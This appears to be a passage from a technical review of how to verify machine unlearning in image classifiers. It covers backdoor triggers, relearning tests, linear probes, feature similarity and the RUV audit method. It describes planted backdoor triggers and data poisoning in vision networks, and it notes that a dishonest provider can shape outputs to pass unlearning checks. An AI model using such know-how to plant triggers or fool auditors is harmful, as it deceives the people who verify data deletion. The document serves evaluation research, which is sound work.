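After projection at the last layer, one step restored the ASR to between 76% and 100%, while networks that had never seen the trigger stayed at 1% or 2%. The projected networks started from worse results than the best in the earlier table, because the last layer was the wrong choice for BadNets and WaNet. After projection at the middle layer, one step barely raised the ASR for those two triggers, but five steps raised it to 98% for BadNets and 66% for WaNet, compared with 4% and 8% for networks that had never seen them.

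The backdoor can return after a single update because projection at the last layer leaves every earlier layer unchanged, so the trigger still produces a strong signal just before the edit. When the researchers trained a new output layer on those earlier features, using the full set of altered and clean images, the ASR was 94% for BadNets, 100% for Blended and 73% for WaNet.

To check whether backdoored networks learn any new trigger quickly, the researchers taught the edited networks a different trigger of the same kind from the same 45 photographs. After one step, the new trigger's ASR was between 1% and 6%, so the quick return was specific to the old trigger. The five-step results are weaker evidence of this for BadNets, because a new patch reached an ASR of 74% on the network with the last-layer edit but only 5% on a network without a backdoor.

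The number of steps also matters for Blended. A network that had never seen the noise learned to respond to it 88% of the time within five steps, so an evaluator who checked only then would compare 100% with 88% and might reasonably find nothing wrong. The difference is clear after one step, when the rates are 100% and 1%.

Slow relearning can also mislead, as SalUn's results show. On Blended and WaNet, its networks relearned the trigger more slowly than networks that had never been trained on it. But when the researchers kept SalUn's hidden layers fixed and trained only a new output layer, the ASR rose to 95% for BadNets, nearly 100% for Blended and 79% for WaNet. The same procedure on networks without a backdoor gave 1.5%, 58% and 2.4%. Relearning may have been slow because it first had to undo the effects of SalUn's random relabelling, which training a new output layer did not require.

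The 58% for Blended is a reason to be cautious about the procedure, because the hidden layers of a network that has never seen the noise already respond to it strongly enough for a new output layer to use. The high figures for BadNets and WaNet are much better evidence that the trigger survived.

The pattern held in nine of ten further combinations of dataset, network, trigger and number of altered images, with the trigger coming back quickly after one step. In the exception, BadNets on CIFAR-100, one step brought the ASR to only 4.5%. Even there, a new output layer trained on the features before the edit restored it to 88%, against 0.3% for a clean network. Projection itself failed in one combination, where 5% of the CIFAR-10 images carried the Blended trigger and the ASR after the edit was still 44.5%.

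None of these experiments deleted a class. They tested only the trigger link, the one thing backdoor ASR is supposed to measure, and the low ASR was misleading even about that. Severe damage to the model can also lower the ASR. On small networks for digits and clothing, NegGrad+ weakened the backdoors but cut clean accuracy to between 69% and 82%. The evaluator therefore needs to report clean accuracy with the ASR, as with forget accuracy.

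### When honest retraining leaves the backdoor in place

A backdoor test can also make a correct deletion look like a failure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues retrained the network from scratch without the 45 altered images the defender had found. The ASR was 94.8% for BadNets, 99.9% for Blended and 76.1% for WaNet, practically the same as before. Retraining removed those 45 images completely, but the new network learned the same trigger from the other 405, which were still in the training data.

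Finding more of the altered images helped only once the defender had found most of them. Retraining still left ASRs of 94.3%, 99.9% and 70.2% when the defender knew a quarter of the 450 images, but the rates dropped to about 1% or less when it knew all of them.

The researchers also searched for the unknown altered images before retraining. They scored each remaining training image by how strongly it aligned with the directions that distinguished the known altered images, and removed those that scored above a threshold. This search missed about 40 of the 405 in each case, but the results were very different.

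| Trigger | Altered images missed (approximate) | Backdoor ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 39 | 1.3 |
| Blended | 45 | 88.6 |
| WaNet | 40 | 3.0 |

The figures are averages over only three seeds, and the Blended result varied widely. Still, about 45 images in a training set of 45,000 were apparently enough to keep one kind of backdoor working most of the time. No single limit on missed images is safe for every trigger.

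This problem is well known in research on corrupted data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) for the point that retraining fails when the defender has found only some of the altered images, because the model still learns the trigger from the rest. They also cite *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that unlearning methods often fail to remove the effects of poisoned data. A backdoor can therefore persist because the unlearning request was incomplete, the method was weak, or both, and the ASR alone can't distinguish these causes.

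The same group also ran their exact deletion method on backdoored images of digits and clothing, and it matched retraining to within rounding error in all 96 tests. When the request left out some of the altered images, exact deletion therefore preserved as much of the backdoor as retraining did. Any backdoor that remained was due to the incomplete request rather than faulty deletion.

The right target for the ASR depends on the purpose of the deletion. If it is to remove the influence of 45 particular images, the reference is a network retrained without those 45, which has an ASR of 94.8% for BadNets. The untouched original nearly matches that at 94.6%, while projection, at 1.5%, removes far more than was requested. If the purpose is to remove the backdoor, the reference is a network retrained without all 450 images, and projection looks much better. Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction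 between untraining particular examples and unlearning a concept applies here too.

In a class deletion, the same mistake happens when the request selects images by label and so misses the 500 stamped automobiles. Retraining without the requested images would then leave the ASR high, even though the other 4,500 automobiles had been removed. Before blaming the method, the evaluator should check whether any stamped image on the original list is still in the retained data. If the budget allows, retraining one model is enough to confirm the cause. If its ASR is also high, the request missed some stamped images.

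### When a surviving trigger is strong evidence

Despite these objections, a planted trigger still has some value. If the request covered every altered image and the trigger still works, the network has very probably kept something it learned from them. For example, in one condition, Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed all 450 altered images from the retained data and fine-tuned the original network for up to three passes. The ASR was still 68.9% for BadNets, 96.3% for Blended and 21.9% for WaNet, compared with 1.1%, 0.1% and 1.3% after retraining.

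For BadNets, a few queries are enough to tell the fine-tuned network from a retrained one. The fine-tuned network would assign the target label to about 21 of 30 stamped test images. If the answers are independent, the chance that a retrained network would assign it to even ten is less than one in a trillion. Variation between retraining runs could not plausibly explain that difference.

This also limits the claim that fine-tuning easily removes backdoors. In the federated experiment the model forgot the backdoored data quickly, while here two of the three triggers survived largely intact. Fine-tuning for only three passes may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a trigger that persists after fine-tuning is clear evidence against forgetting, though its disappearance would be only weak evidence that the model had forgotten.

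The inference also requires that no other training image carry a similar trigger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues discovered this by accident while choosing their control triggers. A network trained with one random noise picture as its trigger learned to respond to noise in general, and gave the target label to 99.9% of images blended with a different noise picture, against 0.0% for a clean network. The other two backdoors were more specific to their triggers, but not completely. A black and white checkerboard patch activated the BadNets backdoor on 12.7% of images, against 1.8% for a clean network, and a new warp activated the WaNet backdoor on 18.5%, against 0.8%.

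An outside user who follows the procedure of Sommer and colleagues estimates the rate for deleted data by querying the model with a new trigger. With Blended, a new noise picture would work almost every time, so the estimate would be close to 100% and the test would have no power. An evaluator who plants several triggers should therefore use different types, not just different patterns of the same type, and test each one on a network trained only on the others.

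Whether a trigger survives unlearning is direct evidence only about the altered images. A method that failed on the 500 stamped cars probably didn't do much better on the other 4,500, but the ASR doesn't measure its effect on those.

A pass is even weaker evidence when whoever deletes the data has a reason to cheat. Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) that a dishonest provider can pass a backdoor check while keeping what the model learned from the deleted data. The check is usually unavailable for data that has already been released because, as Zhou, Fu and Dai point out in *TruVRF* (2024), nobody can add a trigger afterwards.

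## Looking for the class inside the network

Membership attacks, CMIA and backdoor ASR all depend on a model's outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no such test can establish the information claim. Their proof attaches the original network's hidden features to a retrained network through weights of zero, so the features are present but do not affect the outputs.

Take the automobile class again. Let $h_g(x)$ be the retrained network's last hidden features for an image $x$, let $V_g$ and $b_g$ be the weights and biases that turn them into outputs, and let $h_f(x)$ be the original network's features for the same image. The combined network $\tilde g$ is then

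$$\tilde g(x)=\begin{bmatrix}V_g & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}h_g(x)\\ h_f(x)\end{bmatrix}+b_g=V_g\,h_g(x)+b_g.$$

The right-hand side is the retrained network's output, so forget accuracy, U-LiRA's accuracy and the CMIA share must be the same for both networks. But a new linear classifier trained on the combined hidden layer can give $h_g$ zero weight and use $h_f$, so it can fit the automobile label at least as well as a classifier trained on the original network's features.

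The proof assumes that a network may contain spare features. If the auditor knows every feature and only the final linear layer is unknown, the outputs on enough independent images determine that layer. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) gives a related construction that needs no extra branch. ResNet-18 turns 512 features into ten outputs, which leaves at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any output. A network could shift its features for every car along one of those directions, and no output test would detect the shift.

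These results prove only that such networks can exist, not that fine-tuning, SalUn or any other real method produces one. Failing an output test is still good evidence that a model has not forgotten the class. Finding out what real methods leave behind requires measuring inside the networks.

### Deleting an output unit

In the simplest real case, an engineer deletes the automobile output unit. Accuracy on the retained classes cannot fall, because the network can no longer mislabel a truck as an automobile. Measurements of the hidden layers stay exactly the same, as they do after any edit that changes only the outputs.

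Bhattacharjee and colleagues included this trick among 14 methods for making a small network forget the handwritten digit 3, and compared the results with five networks retrained without it. Almost every method, including deleting the unit, brought forget accuracy to 0.6% or less, so accuracy could not be used to rank them, but measurements of the hidden layers could. A new output layer relearned the digit better after gradient-based unlearning than on the retrained networks. After projection, the measurements fell below the range of the retrained networks, a sign of over-unlearning. None of the approximate methods fell within that range on every measurement.

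The result for projection depended on which layer the researchers measured. They calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation between "3" and "not 3" that a linear formula can explain from a layer's activations. It was 0.014 at the edited layer and 0.46 one layer later. The later layer's activations are computed only from the edited layer's, so the edited layer must still have held information about the digit in a form that a linear formula could not use.

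For example, suppose one activation is +1 for half the images of a deleted class, −1 for the other half and 0 for all other images. The deleted class and the other images both average 0, so $R^2$ is zero. Yet if the two groups are the same size, labelling images as the deleted class when their activation is above 0.5 is right 75% of the time. A low linear score at a single layer is therefore weak evidence of removal, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reporting every layer.

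### Probes, relearning and similarity

To run a linear probe, the evaluator freezes the network, records a hidden layer's activations and trains a new linear classifier on them with all the original labels, including the deleted one. The score is the share of deleted-class images that the new classifier labels correctly.

A relearning test lets some of the network's weights change. Yong and colleagues trained unlearned networks on five images of the deleted class and counted the passes needed to recognise 90% of the class's test images. As with the backdoor triggers, if an unlearned network relearns the class faster than a retrained network does, that is a sign that a trace of the class remains.

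Dehghani and colleagues build the artificial data for their relearning test without any images. They draw random vectors with as many numbers as the last hidden layer has features, and feed them straight into the output layer. For each retained class, they keep the vectors that the layer assigns to it most confidently as examples of that class. They relabel the vectors classified least confidently as the deleted class, because these lie near the borders between retained classes, where a network often places images it can no longer classify. They then train only the output layer on this data.

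The random vectors need not resemble real features. Dehghani and colleagues show that a training step helps the network recognise the deleted class if the average of the relabelled vectors points in roughly the same direction as the average feature of that class, apart from a correction term. The training uses no real images of the class, so if the network then recognises real photographs of it, the hidden layers must already have separated them from the other classes.

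Similarity tests compare the features of two networks directly. Yong and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' features for the same images, one row per image, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}.$$

After centring, each entry of $XX^\top$ measures the similarity between one network's features for a pair of images, and CKA measures how closely the two networks' matrices agree. CKA equals 1 when one set of features is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. This invariance is useful because two networks trained from different seeds can learn much the same features in different coordinates.

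| Test | Images needed | Access needed | Role of retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled images of the deleted and retained classes | Hidden activations | Set the target score |
| Relearning from images | A few images of the deleted class, plus test images | All weights | Set the target speed |
| Relearning without images | Test images only, to score the result | Output-layer weights | Set the target score |
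| Feature similarity | Images of the deleted and retained classes | Hidden activations | Form part of the measurement |

### What real methods leave behind

Three studies ran tests of this kind on ResNet-18 networks that had unlearned one CIFAR-10 class. The table gives the percentage of images from the deleted class that each network recognised after the evaluators trained a new output layer or retrained the old one.

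| Model | Linear probe, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (%) | Linear probe, Yong and colleagues (%) | Relearning without images, Dehghani and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 98.2 | – |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 45.1 | 32.7 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 46.0 | 33.2 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | – | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.7 | – | 32.0 |
| Random relabelling | 92.5 | – | 71.6 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | – | 80.9 |
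| Projection | 61.8 | – | – |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 54.2 | – |
| Boundary Shrink | – | 49.4 | 70.5 |
| SSD | – | 70.2 | – |
| Amnesiac unlearning | – | 74.7 | – |
| Bad Teacher | – | – | 96.2 |

The clearest cases are in the first column, where SalUn and random relabelling both reduced test accuracy on the deleted class to zero. A linear probe still identified the class almost as well as before unlearning, and about 15 points better than on a retrained network. The fine-tuned networks in that column are weaker evidence because they had not fully unlearned the class and still labelled 47.7% of it correctly without a probe.

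*An Illusion of Unlearning?* traces these results to the output layer. Late in training, a network's features for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the output weights for the class point in the same direction as that average, a pattern called neural collapse. After unlearning, the output weights for the retained classes still pointed along their class averages, but those for the deleted class had turned away from its average. For an idealised network whose features stay fixed, the paper proves that unlearning by gradient ascent gives the deleted class $k$ the weights $w_k=-(1-\gamma)\mu_k$, which point directly away from the class average $\mu_k$ because $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

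To check this, the researchers froze all the hidden layers and ran the unlearning methods on the output layer alone. Random relabelling then gave 0% accuracy on the deleted class and 93.4% on the retained ones, compared with 0% and 92.9% when it could change the whole network. An edit that cannot remove anything from the hidden layers can therefore give slightly better accuracies.

The evidence from CIFAR-100 is much weaker. After one class was deleted, the probe recognised 67% to 79% of that class's images on the unlearned networks, but 85% on the retrained ones. By that measure, none of the methods left more of the class in the network than retraining did.

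Amnesiac unlearning is the clearest example in the work of Yong and colleagues. The network labelled none of the deleted airplanes correctly and kept 97.9% accuracy on the other classes, so the unlearning looked almost perfect judging by the network's outputs. The probe still recognised 74.68% of the airplanes, compared with 98.2% on the original network and 45.1% on a retrained one.

Bad Teacher, which trains a network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the deleted images, has the highest figure of any unlearning method in the table. Its networks recognised only 1.1% of the deleted class's test images on average before relearning and 96.2% afterwards. Retain accuracy fell by about four points in the process, and Dehghani and colleagues account for such losses in a relearning score:

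$$R_r=1-\max(0,\text{fall in retain accuracy}),\qquad R_f=\max(0,\text{rise in forget accuracy}),\qquad \mathrm{RS}=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}.$$

Calculated from the average accuracies, the score is about 0.95 for Bad Teacher and 0.49 for retraining. The retraining score looks high for a network that recognised only a third of the class. Retain accuracy had barely changed, so $R_r$ was close to 1 and raised the score. The accuracies are easier to interpret than the score.

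Dehghani and colleagues also subtract the score of a network retrained without the same class, which is essential because classes differ so much. After relearning, the retrained CIFAR-10 networks reached between 12.2% and 54.1%, depending on the class. For each method, the researchers report the largest excess over retraining in any class, which shows the worst case but not typical performance. Fine-tuning, for example, has a largest excess of 0.18, though its average recovery is slightly below retraining's.

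SalUn did better on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, its networks recognised 35.7% of the deleted class's images after relearning, compared with 46.7% for retrained networks. On Tiny ImageNet, they recognised 22.8%, compared with 39.4% for retrained networks.

### When internal tests disagree

SCRUB is within three points of retraining in all three columns of the table, but it does worse on feature similarity. Yong and colleagues trained ten networks without the deleted class and used CKA to measure how similar other networks' features for the deleted images were to those of the ten. An eleventh retrained network had an average CKA of 0.80, and the original network, before any unlearning, had 0.58. SCRUB had 0.52, so by this measure it had moved the network's features further from those of retrained networks.

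CKA between pairs of the ten retrained networks was roughly 0.78 to 0.84, and every unlearning method scored below that range. POUR-D, a method designed to change hidden features, scored highest at 0.63. The result depends on the layer, because at the first three of the four layers measured, even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one.

SCRUB's networks also relearned suspiciously fast from five images. They recognised 90% of the class after four or five passes, whereas seven of the ten retrained networks needed 44 to 48 and the other three never reached 90%. But by then SCRUB's networks classified none of the retained test images correctly. They had probably started to label nearly everything as an airplane, which they could do without any memory of the class. SSD's result is better evidence that a trace of the class remained. Its networks needed 25 to 35 passes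 and still had 79% to 83% accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 36% to 58% for the retrained networks that relearned.

For amnesiac unlearning, the results disagree in the opposite direction. The probe recovered most of the class, but none of three runs relearned it from five images, and CKA was only 0.09. The method may have scrambled the features without mixing the airplanes with other classes. A probe trained on thousands of labelled airplanes could then still identify them, but five images would be too few to relearn the class.

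*RULER* compares features one record at a time. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, deleted random records from ten tables of data, such as credit applications, on which they had trained small networks. They tested gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB. All four passed the membership criterion, which required the attack's average balanced accuracy to be within five points of 50%. For each record, the researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between its features in the unlearned network and in a retrained one, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Their main measure is

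$$M_2=\text{average similarity for deleted records}-\text{median similarity for retained records}.$$

If the unlearned network treats deleted records as a retrained network would, $M_2$ should be about zero. It was negative for all four methods at all three deletion sizes, and statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations.

The differences are tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047 on a scale where perfect similarity is 1. Replacing the median with the mean in the formula reversed their sign in five of the 12 combinations. Cosma and Finke state that they found no risk that an attacker could exploit through the outputs alone. The experiment supports the claim that a model can pass a membership test without matching a retrained model internally. It does not show that much information remained, and it did not involve deleting a class.

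Their experiment with faces is closer to class deletion. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify the gender of 158 people and deleted all the photographs of some of them. A second measure, $M_4$, needs no retrained network. It measures how close each deleted photograph's features are to those of the nearest retained photograph, then ranks that closeness against the same measurement for retained photographs. A value of 0.50 means that the deleted photographs are indistinguishable from the retained ones by this measure. The original network scored between 0.73 and 0.94, depending on how much they deleted, and after gradient ascent or fine-tuning the score was still between 0.70 and 0.91.

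However, a fixed target of 0.50 is risky. On the tabular data, retrained networks deviated from 0.50 in much the same way as unlearned ones, so the deviation came from the data, not from failed unlearning.

### How much survives retraining

Internal tests need a retrained baseline, but the studies disagree about whether the deleted class remains linearly separable from the others after retraining. Yong and colleagues conclude from their 45% that it does not, while *An Illusion of Unlearning?* concludes from its 77% that it does. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) recovered deleted classes from retrained features across 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of deleted classes.

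The table shows how the studies measured recovery from retrained ResNet networks.

| Study | Data and network | How the new classifier learned | Deleted class recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Illusion of Unlearning?* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Linear probe on all classes | 77.35 |
| *An Illusion of Unlearning?* | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Linear probe on all classes | 85.20 |
| *An Illusion of Unlearning?* | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Linear probe on all classes | 46.40 |
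| Yong and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 first trained on CIFAR-100 | Linear probe on all classes, ten passes | 45.14 |
| Cai and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Linear probe on all classes, with tuned settings | 75.50 |
| Dehghani and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Output layer retrained on artificial features | 32.72 |

The figure from Dehghani and colleagues is low because their classifier never trained on a real image of the class. The gap between 77% and 45% is harder to explain, because both figures come from linear probes on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10.

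The most likely reason is that Yong and colleagues trained the second probe for only ten passes with a low learning rate. On the original network, each class forms a tight cluster, so a few passes are enough to find the airplanes. A retrained network was never trained to separate airplanes from similar classes such as birds and ships, so a new layer needs more training to find a boundary. A probe whose training stops early can score poorly even if the features would support a better one.

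Two other differences should have the opposite effect. Their network had already trained on CIFAR-100, which should make its features more useful for new classes. They also appear to have scored the probe on the deleted training images, while the other study used test images. The choice of class may matter too, since they report results only for airplanes. Running both probes on the same retrained networks would settle the question.

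Even 45% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so it is not evidence that retraining removes the class from the features. In a control experiment by Cai and colleagues, a probe recognised 75.50% of the deleted CIFAR-100 images from retrained features but only 4.61% from the features of a network with random weights. Most of the recovery therefore comes from what the network learned from the other classes rather than from the probe alone.

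They also found that recovery after retraining tends to be higher when a probe recognises the retained classes more accurately. This makes sense, because a network that can separate 99 kinds of object has learned differences that help separate one more.

The average over 21 classification settings, 80.1% before retraining and 78.4% after, understates how much retraining can change. Some of those settings use a large pretrained network with frozen hidden layers, so retraining changes only the output layer. With a frozen face-recognition network, a probe recognised 98.9% of the deleted people's test photographs both before and after. Retraining can make a larger difference when it changes the whole network. Deleting five classes from a network that outlines objects in photographs reduced the overlap between a new classifier's outlines and the true ones from 67.6% to 42.3%.

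These results are why the target for an internal test is the retrained band and not zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn this into a measure called ProbeGap. For a given layer, with $R(f)$ the probe score of the tested network and $\bar R$ the average score of several retrained ones,

$$\text{ProbeGap}=\left|R(f)-\bar R\right|.$$

The gap between an unlearned network and the retrained networks is reported along with the retrained networks' range. On the CIFAR-10 figures in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, the gap is 15 points for SalUn, which kept too much of the class, 16 for projection, which erased too much, and under three for SCRUB. If the target were a score of zero instead, projection would look best of the three, and retraining itself would fail.

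The evaluator has to run the same probe on every network, with the same images and the same number of passes. Yong and colleagues found 74.7% after amnesiac unlearning, which is almost 30 points above the figure for their own retrained network but would look like a success if compared with the 77% from another study.

### Whether recoverable features count as a failure

Even if researchers agreed on the retrained value, they could still disagree about what a deletion should achieve. Bhattacharjee, Dehghani, Yong and their colleagues all judge unlearning by its distance from retraining. On this view, a deletion request covers the influence of particular images, not what the network would have learned from trucks anyway. Dehghani and colleagues therefore treat easy relearning as evidence of a leftover trace only if the unlearned network relearns the class more easily than the retrained one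 does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also count a score below the band as a fault.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* instead treats a probe score below the retrained network's as an improvement. Cai and colleagues give a practical reason for this. Suppose a face-recognition service deletes a person on request but still sends customers the features it extracts from photographs. A customer with a few pictures of that person can train a classifier on the features of those pictures and recognise the person again, even if the service retrained its network from scratch. They use "knowledge deletion" to mean preventing such recognition, and separate it from removing the influence of the data.

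It has proved difficult to lower the probe score below the retrained value without making another result worse. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* proposes tying each class's output weights to the average of its features, so that unlearning cannot succeed merely by rotating the weights away from those features. Combined with UNSIR, this lowered the CIFAR-10 probe score from 85.3% to 31.2%, well below the retrained value. But the network's own accuracy on the deleted class rose from 0.5% to 12.9%, so it did worse on the prediction claim. Combined with random relabelling, the network still recognised 80.7% of the class without a probe, and the probe score of 85.7% remained above the retrained value.

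ERASE, the method of Cai and colleagues, avoids this trade-off by editing the features that the service sends out instead of the network. When the network predicts a deleted class for an image, ERASE picks a retained class at random and moves the image's features to where it expects that class's features to lie, while matching their typical spread. After the deletion of one CIFAR-100 class, a new linear classifier recognised none of that class's test images and 78.6% of those from the retained classes. ERASE limits what customers can do, but it does not establish the information claim about the network itself, because the unedited network stays on the service's computers with everything it learned about the class.

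Which of these standards applies depends on the request. If the claim is that a model behaves as though it had never trained on a class, retraining defines success, and it is not a failure if features of the class can still be recovered to a degree within the range seen in retrained models. Someone who never wants to be recognised by the service or its customers is asking for more than even perfect retraining would provide.

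### Representation Unlearning Verification

An outside auditor often has no retrained network and cannot inspect the weights. Checking only the outputs is unsafe, because a provider can shape them to deceive the auditor. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) designed Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV) for this situation. RUV compares the hidden activations of the original and unlearned models.

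For a class deletion, the auditor needs both models, the deleted images, an equal number of retained images and some further reference images, including unseen images of the deleted class. The models must run in a system that exposes their activations, but the auditor does not need the weights, gradients or training records. The check then works like this:

1. Run both models on the deleted and retained images, and record the features that enter the output layer.
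2. Score how much each image's features changed in four ways: which units are most active, which direction the features point in, which reference images are nearest, and how close the image is to reference images of its own class.
3. For each kind of change, subtract the retained images' average score from the deleted images' average.
4. Shuffle the "deleted" and "retained" labels many times to find out how large these differences become by chance.
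5. Accept the deletion if the second-largest of the four differences, measured against its own chance variation, exceeds a threshold set from the shuffles.

The score for nearest neighbours is one minus the fraction of neighbours in either model's list that appear in both. If each model lists ten neighbours for an image and four are the same, the lists contain 16 different images, so the score is $1-4/16=0.75$.

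Step 3 is needed because any update can change the features of every image. A network retrained from new random weights represents all images in different coordinates, so feature directions change for retained images as well as deleted ones. A change counts as evidence only if it is larger on the deleted images. Because step 5 uses the second-largest difference, at least two kinds of change must support the decision.

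Zhou, Zhu and Liu tested RUV on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a face dataset, with retraining, sharding and four approximate methods. RUV's average accuracy was 98.9% for class deletions and 94.9% for random samples. It rejected 99.5% of the class-deletion submissions they built to mislead output checks.

RUV checks only whether the features of the deleted images changed more than those of other images, so the 98.9% doesn't show that the class has gone. RUV also has no retrained network for comparison, so a method could pass even if it erased far more than retraining would. The researchers counted SalUn as genuine unlearning, yet in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* a linear probe recognised 92.6% of the deleted CIFAR-10 class after SalUn.

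For class deletions, RUV examines only the features that enter the output layer. An edit could change those features and leave every earlier layer the same, as happened with the backdoor that returned after one training step. An auditor who can already record activations could apply the same comparison to earlier layers, but would have to measure its accuracy there separately.
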